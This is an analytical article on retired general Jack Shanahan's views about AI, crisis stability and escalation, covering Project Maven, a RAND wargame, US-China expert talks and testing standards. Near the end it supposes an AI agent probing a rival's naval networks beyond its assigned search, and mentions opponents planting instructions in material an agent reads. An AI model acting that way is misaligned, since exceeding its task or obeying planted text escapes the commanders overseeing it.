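# Jack Shanahan on AI, escalation risk and crisis stability in conventional conflict

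## Shanahan's background and his first warnings about war at machine speed, 2017–2020

Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who set up and led two Pentagon organisations for putting artificial intelligence (AI) into military use: Project Maven, from 2017, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which he directed until he left the service in 2020. Since 2019 he has argued that AI will make combat too fast for people to follow each step. This bears on an old worry in strategy that a crisis between major powers could turn into a war, or a small war into a large one, without either government wanting it. Shanahan's longest essay on escalation concerns nuclear command. His views on conventional (non-nuclear) conflict are scattered across testimony, interviews and conference talks.

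Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first or to escalate. Burgess Laird, a defence researcher at the American policy institute RAND, explains in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that it depends on how each side builds and positions its forces. The aim is to let a government avoid war without backing down. Unintended escalation occurs when a conflict grows more serious through accident, error or misreading, when neither side meant it to. Both depend on decision time, the time leaders or commanders have to understand events and choose a response. A president with ten minutes is less likely than one with ten hours to learn that the first report was wrong. Machine speed means that automated systems act and react faster than people can follow or approve each step.

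### Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Shanahan began his 36-year career in fighter aviation, first in the F-4 and then in the F-15E, and later worked in command and control, intelligence and policy. In a 2021 interview with ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, he traced Maven to a problem he found after joining the Pentagon's intelligence office in 2015. Drones and other aircraft were collecting more video than people could watch. Analysts watched screens for twelve hours at a time, and most of the video from a long flight might show cloud or empty ground. Shanahan gave the problem to a Marine colonel on his staff. The Defense Department had strong AI research but nothing it could field within a year, so the team went to commercial firms selling computer vision, software that identifies objects in images.

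Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, backed the idea, and Maven started without its own funding. Its official name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Shanahan told ITIF that he and Work liked the term "algorithmic warfare" because they foresaw "algorithms against algorithms", so by his own later account he had the idea behind his 2019 warning from the start. Four start-ups had contracts within four months, and Google joined two months later. To get training data, Shanahan's team sent people in pickup trucks to fetch video tapes. The first model reached combat operations within half a year, though Shanahan called it crude and brittle. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, and Google promised to leave the project by the end of 2019, as VentureBeat reported.

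The Pentagon ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to spread this kind of work across the armed forces. Shanahan had been its director for little more than two months when he appeared before a Senate subcommittee in March 2019. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021) records the hearing in full. At the time of the hearing, the center had 30 people, and its first two projects were predicting faults in H-60 helicopters and helping the response to wildfires and hurricanes. So when Shanahan began talking about combat in microseconds, he was describing a war he expected, while his office worked mostly on maintenance and disaster relief. By 2026 he was discussing AI-assisted strikes in the war in Iran on a Council on Foreign Relations panel.

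### "Algorithm against algorithm"

In November 2019 Shanahan spoke in Washington at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had set up. He shared the stage with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs. According to VentureBeat, Shanahan predicted that the speed, disorder and bloodshed of a future war would shock Americans, and that the fighting would play out "maybe in microseconds at times". Such a fight, he said, "has to be algorithm against algorithm".

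No ship or missile does anything militarily significant in a microsecond, a millionth of a second, so the phrase is literally true only of software and electronics: jamming, cyber attack, and the calculation that assigns an interceptor to a target. His qualifiers, "maybe" and "at times", allow for this.

Shanahan concluded that the US military needs AI, because a side that sends people against the other side's machines runs "an unacceptably high risk of losing". He also concluded that the military needs rigorous test and evaluation, which means checking how a system performs, and where it fails, before and during its use. Without that, he warned, AI might "take on a life of its own, so to speak". He wanted service members at every level to have the technology and experiment with it, though he granted that this decentralised approach would carry more risk.

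The first of these conclusions concerns defeat. The second raises escalation only by implication, since a system with a life of its own might do things that nobody ordered. The reported remarks do not explain how a fight at that speed would escalate. In its final report, the Commission explicitly warned that unchecked global use of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons could bring "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". The Arms Control Association likens this passage to misgivings Shanahan had expressed, and counts four pages on reducing such dangers in the 756-page report.

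### How an exchange could outrun its leaders

Suppose two fleets face each other in a crisis with their defences set to automatic. A sensor on one ship mistakes a patrol drone for an incoming missile, and the ship's defence system shoots the drone down. The rival fleet's system detects the launch and the loss of the drone, classifies them as an attack, jams the ship's radar and fires on the ship. The first fleet's sensors now detect a real attack. By the time an officer has worked out what happened and reached the capital, each government can cite damage to its own side, so the original mistake hardly matters.

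At a 2019 Senate hearing where Shanahan testified, Peter Highnam, deputy director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, showed senators a photograph of a panda overlaid with faint digital noise. A person would still recognize the panda, but a highly trained classifier labelled it a gibbon with high certainty. Similarly, a small sticker on a stop sign caused software to classify it as a speed-limit sign.

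In a hypothetical case where consulting the capital takes 20 minutes and each automated response takes 2 seconds, the two sides could exchange 600 responses, 300 each, before the consultation ended. A 5-minute consultation would still leave time for 150.

Real forces would be slower than this. Software may select a response in two seconds, but the response then has to reach its target. If each response is a missile that flies for five minutes, and the other side answers only after it lands, four fit into the same 20 minutes. Launchers also run out of missiles. Much of the automation is defensive, and an interceptor that destroys a genuine incoming missile gives the rival's system nothing new to respond to. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, lists cyber and electronic defence, missile defence and the systems that protect vehicles from rockets among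 those that run at machine speed. Loitering munitions, decoys and decision-support systems (software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides) are mostly slow enough for a person to approve each step.

Commanders can also choose how much to delegate. A human "in the loop" makes the final decision, while a human "on the loop" supervises a machine that acts by itself and can intervene if needed. According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), the Pentagon's standard phrase had by then changed from "in the loop" to "on the loop", partly because waiting for a person is too slow for cyber defence. The figure of six hundred responses therefore applies to jamming and cyber operations. The number for missiles is closer to a handful, which can still be enough to sink a ship.

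Speed can also create pressure to strike first. Laird argues that a government facing weapons that can attack suddenly and in mass may fear that waiting will leave it too weak to respond. Once fighting has started, if one side eases off to make room for diplomacy, a system programmed to exploit every tactical opening could treat the lull as one. These are deductions about weapons that hardly existed in 2020. RAND had tried to test in a game whether anything similar would happen.

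### RAND's wargame

The study was RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, including Laird. In their scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. Wong wrote in *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that they wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

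In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article's account of the moves, China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. The attack made little difference because the carrier was old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans did not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

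China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The two allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which took casualties and withdrew out of range. The game stopped there, but the American side said it would have considered striking China's carriers next.

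Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature", and that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. She and her colleagues concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. They also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of restraint. In their analysis, the safest arrangement had people making the decisions and machines doing the fighting, because errors are easier to catch and losses easier to bear. The most dangerous was the reverse, and China's side came closest to it. Japan and the United States leaned towards the safer arrangement, but their caution left China to decide when to escalate.

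The move-by-move account only loosely supports the conclusion about speed. The crisis escalated because of a blockade whose purpose the other side could not understand and a belief that sinking or shooting down unmanned craft was low-stakes. Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, which was a political judgement rather than a reflex. The game is stronger evidence that AI can confuse an opponent than that wars will escalate out of control in microseconds.

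It is also a single game, and other players might have stopped at the blockade. No second group played the same crisis without AI, so nobody can say how much of the escalation the machines caused. The machines were imaginary, so their behaviour rested on assumptions about future software. Wong and her colleagues called the work exploratory and asked for more games. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, doubts that games built to simulate combat can answer political questions such as how to control escalation. The later crisis simulations in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* did compare groups. Researchers at the Washington think tank ran them in early 2023 as a randomised trial, varying what experienced players knew about a rival's level of AI.

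### Speed and testing

Shanahan's two conclusions seem to conflict, since a military that fears losing to faster machines has a reason to cut testing short. His remedy in 2019 was to start small. According to Breaking Defense, he told an audience at Georgetown University in September that the center would begin with narrow uses, such as a small drone that helps clear a cave, and prove they worked before any large-scale production.

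Four years later, he addressed the conflict directly in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI. He wrote that there was "no inherent contradiction". The armed forces could field a basic working version early, keep developers, testers and users in constant contact, try the system in exercises and wargames, and decide who may accept which risks. Testing would continue throughout a system's life instead of being a final check.

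This is sensible advice for running a programme, and Maven's crude first model, which improved with use, is an example of it. The advice is less convincing as an answer to escalation. In the same testimony, Shanahan describes the United States and China rushing out systems that may be "untested, unproven, and potentially unsafe" because each is sure the other is racing ahead. He calls this peacetime race to deploy an escalatory spiral, and the pressure it creates makes careful testing less likely. Testing is also technically difficult, because the sequence that starts with a misread drone depends on how two rival systems behave together. The Pentagon can test its own software against its own simulations, but neither side can test with the other's actual system.

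### Russia and China

There is little on record from Shanahan about Russia in these years. In his prepared statement to the Senate in March 2019, he grouped Russia with China as competitors whose military AI spending threatened to erode American advantages and destabilise the international order. At Georgetown, he said he did not see either country testing with the rigour he claimed for the United States. Neither the statement nor the reported part of the talk describes how a crisis with Moscow might escalate.

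Laird does describe one, set in the Baltic region around 2030. NATO uses swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, Russia's exclave on the Baltic, as part of a campaign to drive out a Russian invasion force. NATO regards this as conventional war. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, and its leaders could mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to disarm them, which would give them a reason to use nuclear weapons while they still can. Speed makes this worse by leaving less time to explain, but the danger arises because the targets serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and testing the swarm would not change that.

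Shanahan told ITIF in 2021 that Chinese military AI was "a little bit of a black hole". He said American intelligence agencies had not known what to collect, and that he had set up a team at the center to work on the problem. This lack of information weakens the comparison of testing standards he had made two years earlier. He supposed that the Chinese would say much the same about the United States, and he did not want a repeat of the "missile gap", the mistaken Cold War belief that the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead in missiles.

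In 2019 Shanahan already favoured talks, but he disliked the term "arms control" for what was largely a commercial technology and preferred to start with international rules and norms of behaviour. In his 2023 testimony he recommended both official talks between governments (Track 1) and unofficial talks between experts, often former officials (Track 2). He wanted these to start with the United States and China and to include defence representatives with hands-on experience of AI. After retiring he joined unofficial talks with Chinese experts himself.

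## Talks with Chinese experts on weapons accidents, 2020–2024

Shanahan joined the unofficial talks around 2020, soon after he left the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's May 2024 article *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* gives the fullest public account, drawing on separate interviews with Shanahan and an anonymous former senior US official. The former official described the exercises about weapons accidents, while Shanahan spoke mostly about definitions, testing and his reasons for taking part.

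### How the talks worked

Participants in a Track 2 meeting cannot commit their governments to anything, which makes it easier for them to speak openly. Their influence on policy comes through personal contacts. Before the Thailand meeting in May 2024, the American team met Pentagon officials who worked on policy and emerging technology, and planned to meet them again afterwards. One anonymous participant said that former officials could debrief their old colleagues "over a beer", and hoped the Chinese did the same.

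This participant also believed that Track 2 had helped put AI on the agenda when Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. That summit led to the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva at about the same time as the Thailand meeting. The claim about Track 2 is plausible, since officials rarely raise a subject with their leaders before they understand it, but the participant had a stake in the Track 2 talks.

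The DefenseScoop article does not name the organisers of Shanahan's talks, but two published documents fit its description of the agenda. One is a code of conduct for AI-enabled military systems, which Chinese, American and other experts spent two years drafting in meetings convened by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss-based mediation organisation. The other is a white paper on testing, which Chinese, American, Indian and European experts finished in December 2024 after nearly two years' work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where Shanahan is now a fellow, summarises it in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). INHR, a group that mediates on AI, hosts the full text. Neither project's description names Shanahan, so the link to his talks is an inference from subject and dates. Some Russians attended earlier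 meetings that led to the white paper, but Shanahan's remarks to DefenseScoop concern only China.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, which is easy to confuse with this one. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), counts 14 rounds. The dialogue's participants also worked on definitions and published a glossary in August 2024.

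When Shanahan arrived, his group was drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for the military use of autonomous weapons. He recalled that the Chinese experts understood the term "lethal autonomous weapons" differently and that "we were talking past each other". The two sides grasped the difference only after they had put their definitions in print. Translation was part of the problem, because the Chinese term for what Americans called a "system" might be translated as "platform".

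In its 2018 position paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China said the basic characteristics of these weapons include that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they kill indiscriminately. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Two delegations using these definitions could both endorse strict limits on autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether a particular drone was one.

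The group then turned to test and evaluation. According to the former official, the Chinese participants liked to start from broad principles, and the Americans used case studies and simulated crises to show that principles alone would not help two militaries in a real incident. By May 2024 the Americans hoped to finalise a set of testing standards. The next subject was to be generative AI and chemical and biological weapons.

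Espionage is a common worry about such meetings. The former official assumed that someone at every session was there to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind, because the Americans wanted Beijing to hear their arguments and an intelligence report would get them there faster. That reasoning is fair for general arguments about safety, but would be poor if a participant let slip how a particular American weapon fails.

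Shanahan said he "understands completely" why people are pessimistic about these talks and that he could be cynical himself. But he thought the two countries should try, given what was at stake with autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command. "I walk into every meeting with my eyes wide open," he said. Outsiders can't judge from these remarks whether the Chinese side is negotiating in good faith.

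### The pilot and the algorithm

One of the exercises the former official described involved two countries, which the organisers called Green-Land and Blue-Land to avoid naming China and the United States. One country's weapon hits a plane and kills the other country's pilot. The side that fired has to convince the other that the attack was unintended and caused by an algorithm's mistake. The participants quickly recognised that neither Washington nor Beijing would believe this explanation from the other.

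Suppose the weapon was Blue-Land's. Green-Land knows whose weapon killed its pilot, but not whether Blue-Land's leaders ordered the shot, a local commander acted alone, or the software misread the plane. Blue-Land's denial hardly helps, because Blue-Land would probably say the same thing in all three cases. The weapon's computer logs might show what happened, but Blue-Land holds them and has had time to alter them.

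In an example with invented numbers, Green-Land initially sees a 20 per cent chance that an incident was an accident. Blue-Land would always claim an accident after a real one, and would do so nine times in ten after a deliberate attack. Hearing the claim should therefore raise Green-Land's estimate only from 20 to about 22 per cent. Investigators whom Green-Land trusts might try to reproduce the error by running the same software on the same sensor data. If they would succeed after half of all real accidents but after only one in 20 deliberate attacks, success should raise the estimate from 20 to about 71 per cent.

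The investigators can do this only if Blue-Land kept the exact version of the software, the sensor data and dated results from earlier tests. Green-Land also needs a reason, dating from before the pilot's death, to trust those records. Documents that first appear a week after the incident will look like an excuse. As the former official argued, a military that has not worked on safety standards and transparency beforehand cannot prove that it killed someone by accident.

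The official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". The organisers designed it partly to demonstrate this point, so it is weak evidence of how real leaders would behave. It also leaves out the time an investigation takes. Investigating an air crash can take a year or more, while Green-Land's leaders may have to respond within days. An agreed procedure could still help in those first days. Blue-Land could ground every weapon of the same type, a sacrifice that would be more convincing than a statement. Green-Land's leaders could tell an angry public that they were waiting for the findings.

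### Does it matter that a person died?

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested one part of this story in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He ran seven short games with 28 players who had military experience. In each game, a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally, and the team had 30 minutes to write a response plan. Three teams learned that the plane's four crew members had died. The other four teams had the same scenario with a Predator drone instead.

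All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. None of the four that lost a drone did. They proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Seven games are very few, but the split is hard to attribute to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the three recommendations for strikes would fall on exactly those three teams one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who on average chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived.

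Two real cases fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The role-play therefore deals with the more dangerous kind of accident, in which a person dies. But Lin-Greenberg varied only the victim, not whether a person or a machine had fired or whether the attacker blamed a software fault, so his games cannot show whether anyone would believe such a claim. In a game that tested this, the pilot would die every time, and only some teams would receive a testing record and an offer of an investigation. The game would also need Chinese players, because Lin-Greenberg's games and survey tested only how Americans would respond.

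Governments may take more risks when they replace crews with machines, although Lin-Greenberg's results might suggest that doing so makes a crisis safer. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports his warning that leaders who see drones as cheap may get into more military confrontations. If each incident is half as likely to escalate but there are three times as many incidents, the total risk rises by half. RAND's wargame took a similar course, from the loss of uncrewed craft to the first deaths. Lin-Greenberg regards the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

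### Testing standards and investigations

The former official wanted the United States and China to agree on what would happen after an accident. China would probably not let the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, examine a Chinese accident, and the official thought the United States would be just as reluctant to let China lead an investigation. So the group was trying to write standards for an investigation that both countries could trust. An incident might be a death or the loss of equipment, from a tank to a ship. Investigators would find the cause, and the owner would keep the weapon out of service until it fixed the fault.

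The December 2024 white paper includes a version of this idea among its 22 recommended practices. A fuller text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), suggests that standards for "high consequence incidents" could specify which incidents call for an investigation, whether it should take place "within or beyond national jurisdiction", how investigators would handle classified information, and how much the owner would disclose about the cause and the repair. It says only that governments "should consider" such standards, and it leaves open who would investigate, although a great deal depends on that in the role-play.

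Most of the other practices concern testing before anything goes wrong. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that testing AI is different enough from testing ordinary hardware and software to need its own discussion. According to the CNAS summary, this is because an AI system learns from data, its workings are often opaque, and it may change after the military has begun to use it. The practices therefore include the lifelong testing that Shanahan had recommended in 2023, tests of how a system works together with older equipment, and "red teams" that try to break the system.

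No outsider can verify that a military has followed these practices. The records that would best convince a rival would also show it how to fool the weapon. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss this problem in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study of confidence-building measures (steps such as hotlines, notifications and shared rules that lower the risk of rivals misreading each other). They suggest publishing how a military tests its AI without revealing technical capabilities, and the white paper recommends much the same. This could show Green-Land that Blue-Land has a serious testing system, but somebody would still have to see the classified records to learn why a weapon fired on a particular day.

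Horowitz and Scharre also raise the objection that good advice on testing could help a rival build better weapons. Whether this hurts the United States depends on when the weapons are used. In a tense peacetime encounter, both countries gain if neither side's weapons fire by mistake, but in a war, the United States is worse off if Chinese missiles work properly.

The former official also recalled a Chinese official saying something like "we need a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he would really accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident, and he asked what the toll would be: "One dead American?" He may have been joking. The figure means little without knowing what it measures. If it were the chance of completing each mission safely, a weapon would have only about a 6 per cent chance of safely completing ten in a row. The white paper sets no common figure. For systems that use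 generative AI, the fuller text calls for errors in critical functions to stay within "negligible limits" and leaves each military to define them.

### A vehicle that cannot call home

At the Council on Foreign Relations panel in June 2026, Shanahan described a harder case that he had studied with a subcommittee of IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards. The group spent more than a year on it. In the scenario, an uncrewed underwater vehicle is operating autonomously and cannot communicate with its owners in time for them to make its decisions, while its AI model performs worse and worse.

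Shanahan said that any model "drifts over time" as it meets new data. This can happen without any change to the software. A model that learned to recognise ships and seabed from recordings made in one place may do worse in water with different temperatures, traffic and noise. An underwater vehicle will therefore need updates, but it may have to surface to receive them, which can give away its position. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is working on the problem through Project AMMO. Shanahan also said that small vehicles will run into things, although the size of the ocean makes it tempting to assume they won't.

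He did not say what such a vehicle might hit. If it hit a Chinese submarine, the problem from the role-play would recur in a worse form. If the vehicle reported once a day, the US Navy would learn of a collision 12 hours later on average, and perhaps never if the vehicle sank. China might demand an explanation before the Navy knew about the collision, and an honest reply of "we don't know" would sound evasive.

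An update can also invalidate earlier tests. If the Navy tested one version of the model and then sent the vehicle another, the records describe software that was no longer on board. The white paper's fuller text recommends that militaries retest a system before sending it to a different environment and plan how they will update models in the field. It warns especially about systems that keep learning during operations, since they may end up in a state that nobody has tested.

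Lack of contact also makes it harder to stop a conflict. Horowitz and Scharre point out that leaders who agree to a ceasefire may be unable to recall a machine they cannot communicate with. The same problem has occurred with human troops. In the War of 1812, American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had made peace, because the news had not reached them.

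### An incidents agreement for machines

The most developed proposal in the 2021 CNAS report is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Horowitz and Scharre model it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships and arranged regular consultations. The proposed agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near a rival's forces. It could require countries to give notice before sending them into disputed areas, and it might include a hotline.

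The agreement has an advantage over testing standards because China can watch how an American drone flies and see whether it keeps to the rules, even though it cannot read the drone's code. The agreement would mainly help prevent accidents by keeping machines apart, and would help less once a pilot was dead. A hotline would let Blue-Land call within minutes, but the caller could offer only the denial that Green-Land does not believe. The two approaches work better together, with rules to make accidents rarer and test records to help explain those that still happen.

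They consider a rule that autonomous systems should never fire first. If every country followed it, no machine would start a fight, provided the machines recognised attacks correctly. A ship that mistakes a patrol drone for a missile will fire the first shot, even though its software classifies the shot as return fire.

The underwater vehicle shows another limit. Rivals cannot easily watch activity under the sea, and navies value these vehicles partly because they are hard to find. Horowitz and Scharre suggest using lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous a machine is, which could work for a patrol boat but would defeat the purpose of a hidden vehicle. They also suggest keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas. As they acknowledge, the most dangerous areas are those that countries dispute, and a government may fear that staying away would weaken its claim.

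The United States and China already have agreements to prevent incidents between crewed forces, including a 1998 agreement on maritime consultation and a 2014 memorandum on safety in air and sea encounters, but incidents have continued. According to an article in China-US Focus, a hotline for AI incidents may be of little value because earlier crisis channels between the two countries have worked badly, and unofficial talks about practice will probably be more productive than official ones. Horowitz and Scharre write that unofficial (Track 2) talks carry little risk because they bind nobody, but that this also limits what they can achieve. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set no rules for accidents with conventional ones.

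There has been some Chinese interest in going further. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, publicly called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and he too cited the 1972 agreement. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren later proposed a permanent official forum that would draw on experience with the 1998 agreement. They argue that the two countries can keep such a forum going if it meets regularly, sticks to a narrow subject and gives both sides something they want. Accident investigation would probably suit the forum better than a general discussion of military AI, since either country might have to explain a pilot's death.

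## How AI errors in conventional systems could mislead leaders, 2025

In the role-play about the dead pilot, people had to explain a mistake a machine had made. AI can also introduce errors earlier, in the information leaders use to work out what is happening. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an essay for the magazine Arms Control Today, Shanahan (2025) treats a machine that launches nuclear weapons as a well-understood danger that governments can ban fairly easily. He worries more about AI in ordinary sensors, intelligence analysis and decision-support systems, which may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

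Shanahan starts with the summit in Lima in November 2024, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is not binding, and he calls it an opening move. It is also narrower than some earlier wording. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, though they did not mention AI. A draft of the American-led declaration on military AI had similar language, but the final version dropped every reference to nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a president who acts on a false report is still the one deciding, so AI can contribute to a disaster even if both countries keep to the Lima agreement.

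Shanahan's argument includes conventional forces because no clear boundary separates them from nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems. Ordinary radars, aircraft and networks in every service feed information into these systems or could do so. Shanahan says the AI used in Project Maven, his former programme, could affect a nuclear decision, though it seems unrelated. The information that feeds into nuclear command would also help a government decide whether to sink a ship or send fighters, so most of his reasoning also applies to a conventional crisis, although he does not analyse one.

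### Four pathways

The first pathway is a cascade, in which a flawed model, or one that an enemy has tampered with, produces a wrong output and the next system uses it as if it were correct. Shanahan adds emergent behaviour, meaning unprogrammed results that arise from how simpler parts interact. For example, warning software might raise its threat score whenever it receives more reports of enemy activity. Commanders would respond to a high score by sending more drones, which would find more activity and raise the score again. This could happen with every part working as designed, and the enemy may have done nothing new. An opponent could also start the loop deliberately with a few decoys.

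The second pathway is AI in adjacent systems, which can mislead leaders who do not know they are relying on it. An analyst who knows that software identified a vehicle can ask to see the image, but a minister several levels higher may read only that missile launchers have left their base. Without knowing that a machine was involved, the minister cannot guard against trusting it too much. Adjacent systems may also be easier targets, since an opponent may find it simpler to fool an ordinary camera than to break into a closely guarded warning network.

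The third source of error is large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In September 2025 Shanahan judged them too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Only two nuclear attacks have taken place, so there is very little experience to train a model on. Better models would answer part of this criticism, but he also worries about how their output passes from one document to the next. A staff officer might use a chatbot to summarise forty reports about a port. The summary goes into a regional assessment, the assessment goes into a military plan, and by then nobody remembers that a chatbot wrote the summary. If the chatbot had changed "may be loading missiles" to "is loading missiles", each later reader would take the loading as fact. Opponents can also use the same technology to write disinformation for a particular audience or fake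 a recording of a leader making a threat.

The fourth pathway is AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Shanahan thinks it will be much harder to enforce limits on an agent than to direct it to a task. For example, an agent ordered to find a rival's submarines might start probing the rival's naval networks, which the rival could mistake for preparation for an attack. A supervisor who has approved a hundred sensible requests may approve the probing too. An opponent might also plant instructions in material the agent reads.

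Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes all four worse. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on a monitoring task. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events the aid did not point out, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led American crews to fire on friendly aircraft. Shanahan is "equally wary" of people who dismiss a machine's warning in favour of gut instinct.

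### A chain of five steps

An invented example shows how quickly small errors add up. A satellite photographs vehicles leaving a base. One model detects them, a second identifies them as missile launchers, and a third matches them to a particular brigade. A language model combines this with other reports into an assessment that the brigade is preparing to fire, and decision-support software ranks the possible responses. If each of these five steps is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95^5), so nearly one briefing in four contains a mistake.

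Human checks can recover most of the lost reliability. If an analyst reviews each step, corrects four errors in five and adds none, each step becomes 99 per cent reliable and the whole chain about 95 per cent. If automation bias means the analyst corrects only one error in five, the chain reaches 82 per cent. A single check at the end could work as well as five only if the last reviewer were equally good at spotting mistakes, which is unlikely if the reviewer sees the summary and not the photograph.

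Real errors are often not independent. Suppose all five programs use the same map and all fail together, only when it is wrong, one time in 20. The chain would then be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent if the errors were independent. Shared errors do harm when leaders use one source to confirm another. Two independent sources that are each wrong one time in 20 will both be wrong only one time in 400. If both depend on the same map, they will both be wrong one time in 20, and their agreement will look like proof that they are right.

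The 95 per cent figure is also unreliable when an adversary uses deliberate deception, because it comes from tests in which nobody was trying to fool the system. If decoys cut the accuracy of each step to 80 per cent, the whole chain would be right only about a third of the time. None of these figures comes from Shanahan, who offers no estimate of how often such errors occur. Some errors would be harmless, and later steps might correct earlier ones.

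### Which remedies carry over

Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to start detailed studies now, because in a crisis "there may be no time" to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. The studies should map where AI could influence decisions, from the most likely effects to the most dangerous, and he explicitly includes conventional weapons, sensors and networks. In a conventional confrontation at sea, for example, an admiral would benefit from knowing that three apparently separate reports came from one model. The studies would be a huge job. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that wargames are crucial but insufficient.

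Red teaming carries over just as easily, and so does preparing people to step in quickly when software behaves unexpectedly. In a conventional battle, a crew that turns off a suspect targeting model would need to have practised working without it. Even then, people may notice the fault too late when weapons act at machine speed.

Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. Conventional staffs produce far more assessments, and if most of those assessments involve AI, a general label will soon be useless to readers. A note beside each claim a model produced would be more useful.

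He also proposes firm limits on agents only in nuclear command, where he doubts agents belong at all. Applying those limits to all conventional operations would conflict with his 2019 case for fighting "algorithm against algorithm". His public pledges of human control and possible outright bans also apply to nuclear weapons. He thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, the idea that serious possible harm justifies caution before there is proof.

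Shanahan grants that AI could also make nuclear rivals safer. It could improve early warning, give leaders a clearer view of events, help inspectors verify arms agreements and make warheads safer. The first two would also help in a conventional crisis. But AI's ability to track forces can be dangerous if it finds missile submarines or mobile launchers, because their owner may then feel pressure to strike first. Shanahan thinks greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or reducing the human role in them, would probably do more harm than good.

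### The "AI arms race"

Shanahan gave at least two interviews in 2025 about competition with China. The May episode, The Trajectory's *Jack Shanahan* (2025), opened a series on international cooperation and had "Avoiding an AI Race While Keeping America Strong" in its title. In July, Frazier and Shanahan (2025) discussed AI in defence on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on the legal site Lawfare. The podcast's summary describes the conversation as a challenge to the "AI arms race" narrative. These descriptions come from the hosts and indicate Shanahan's general position but not his reasons.

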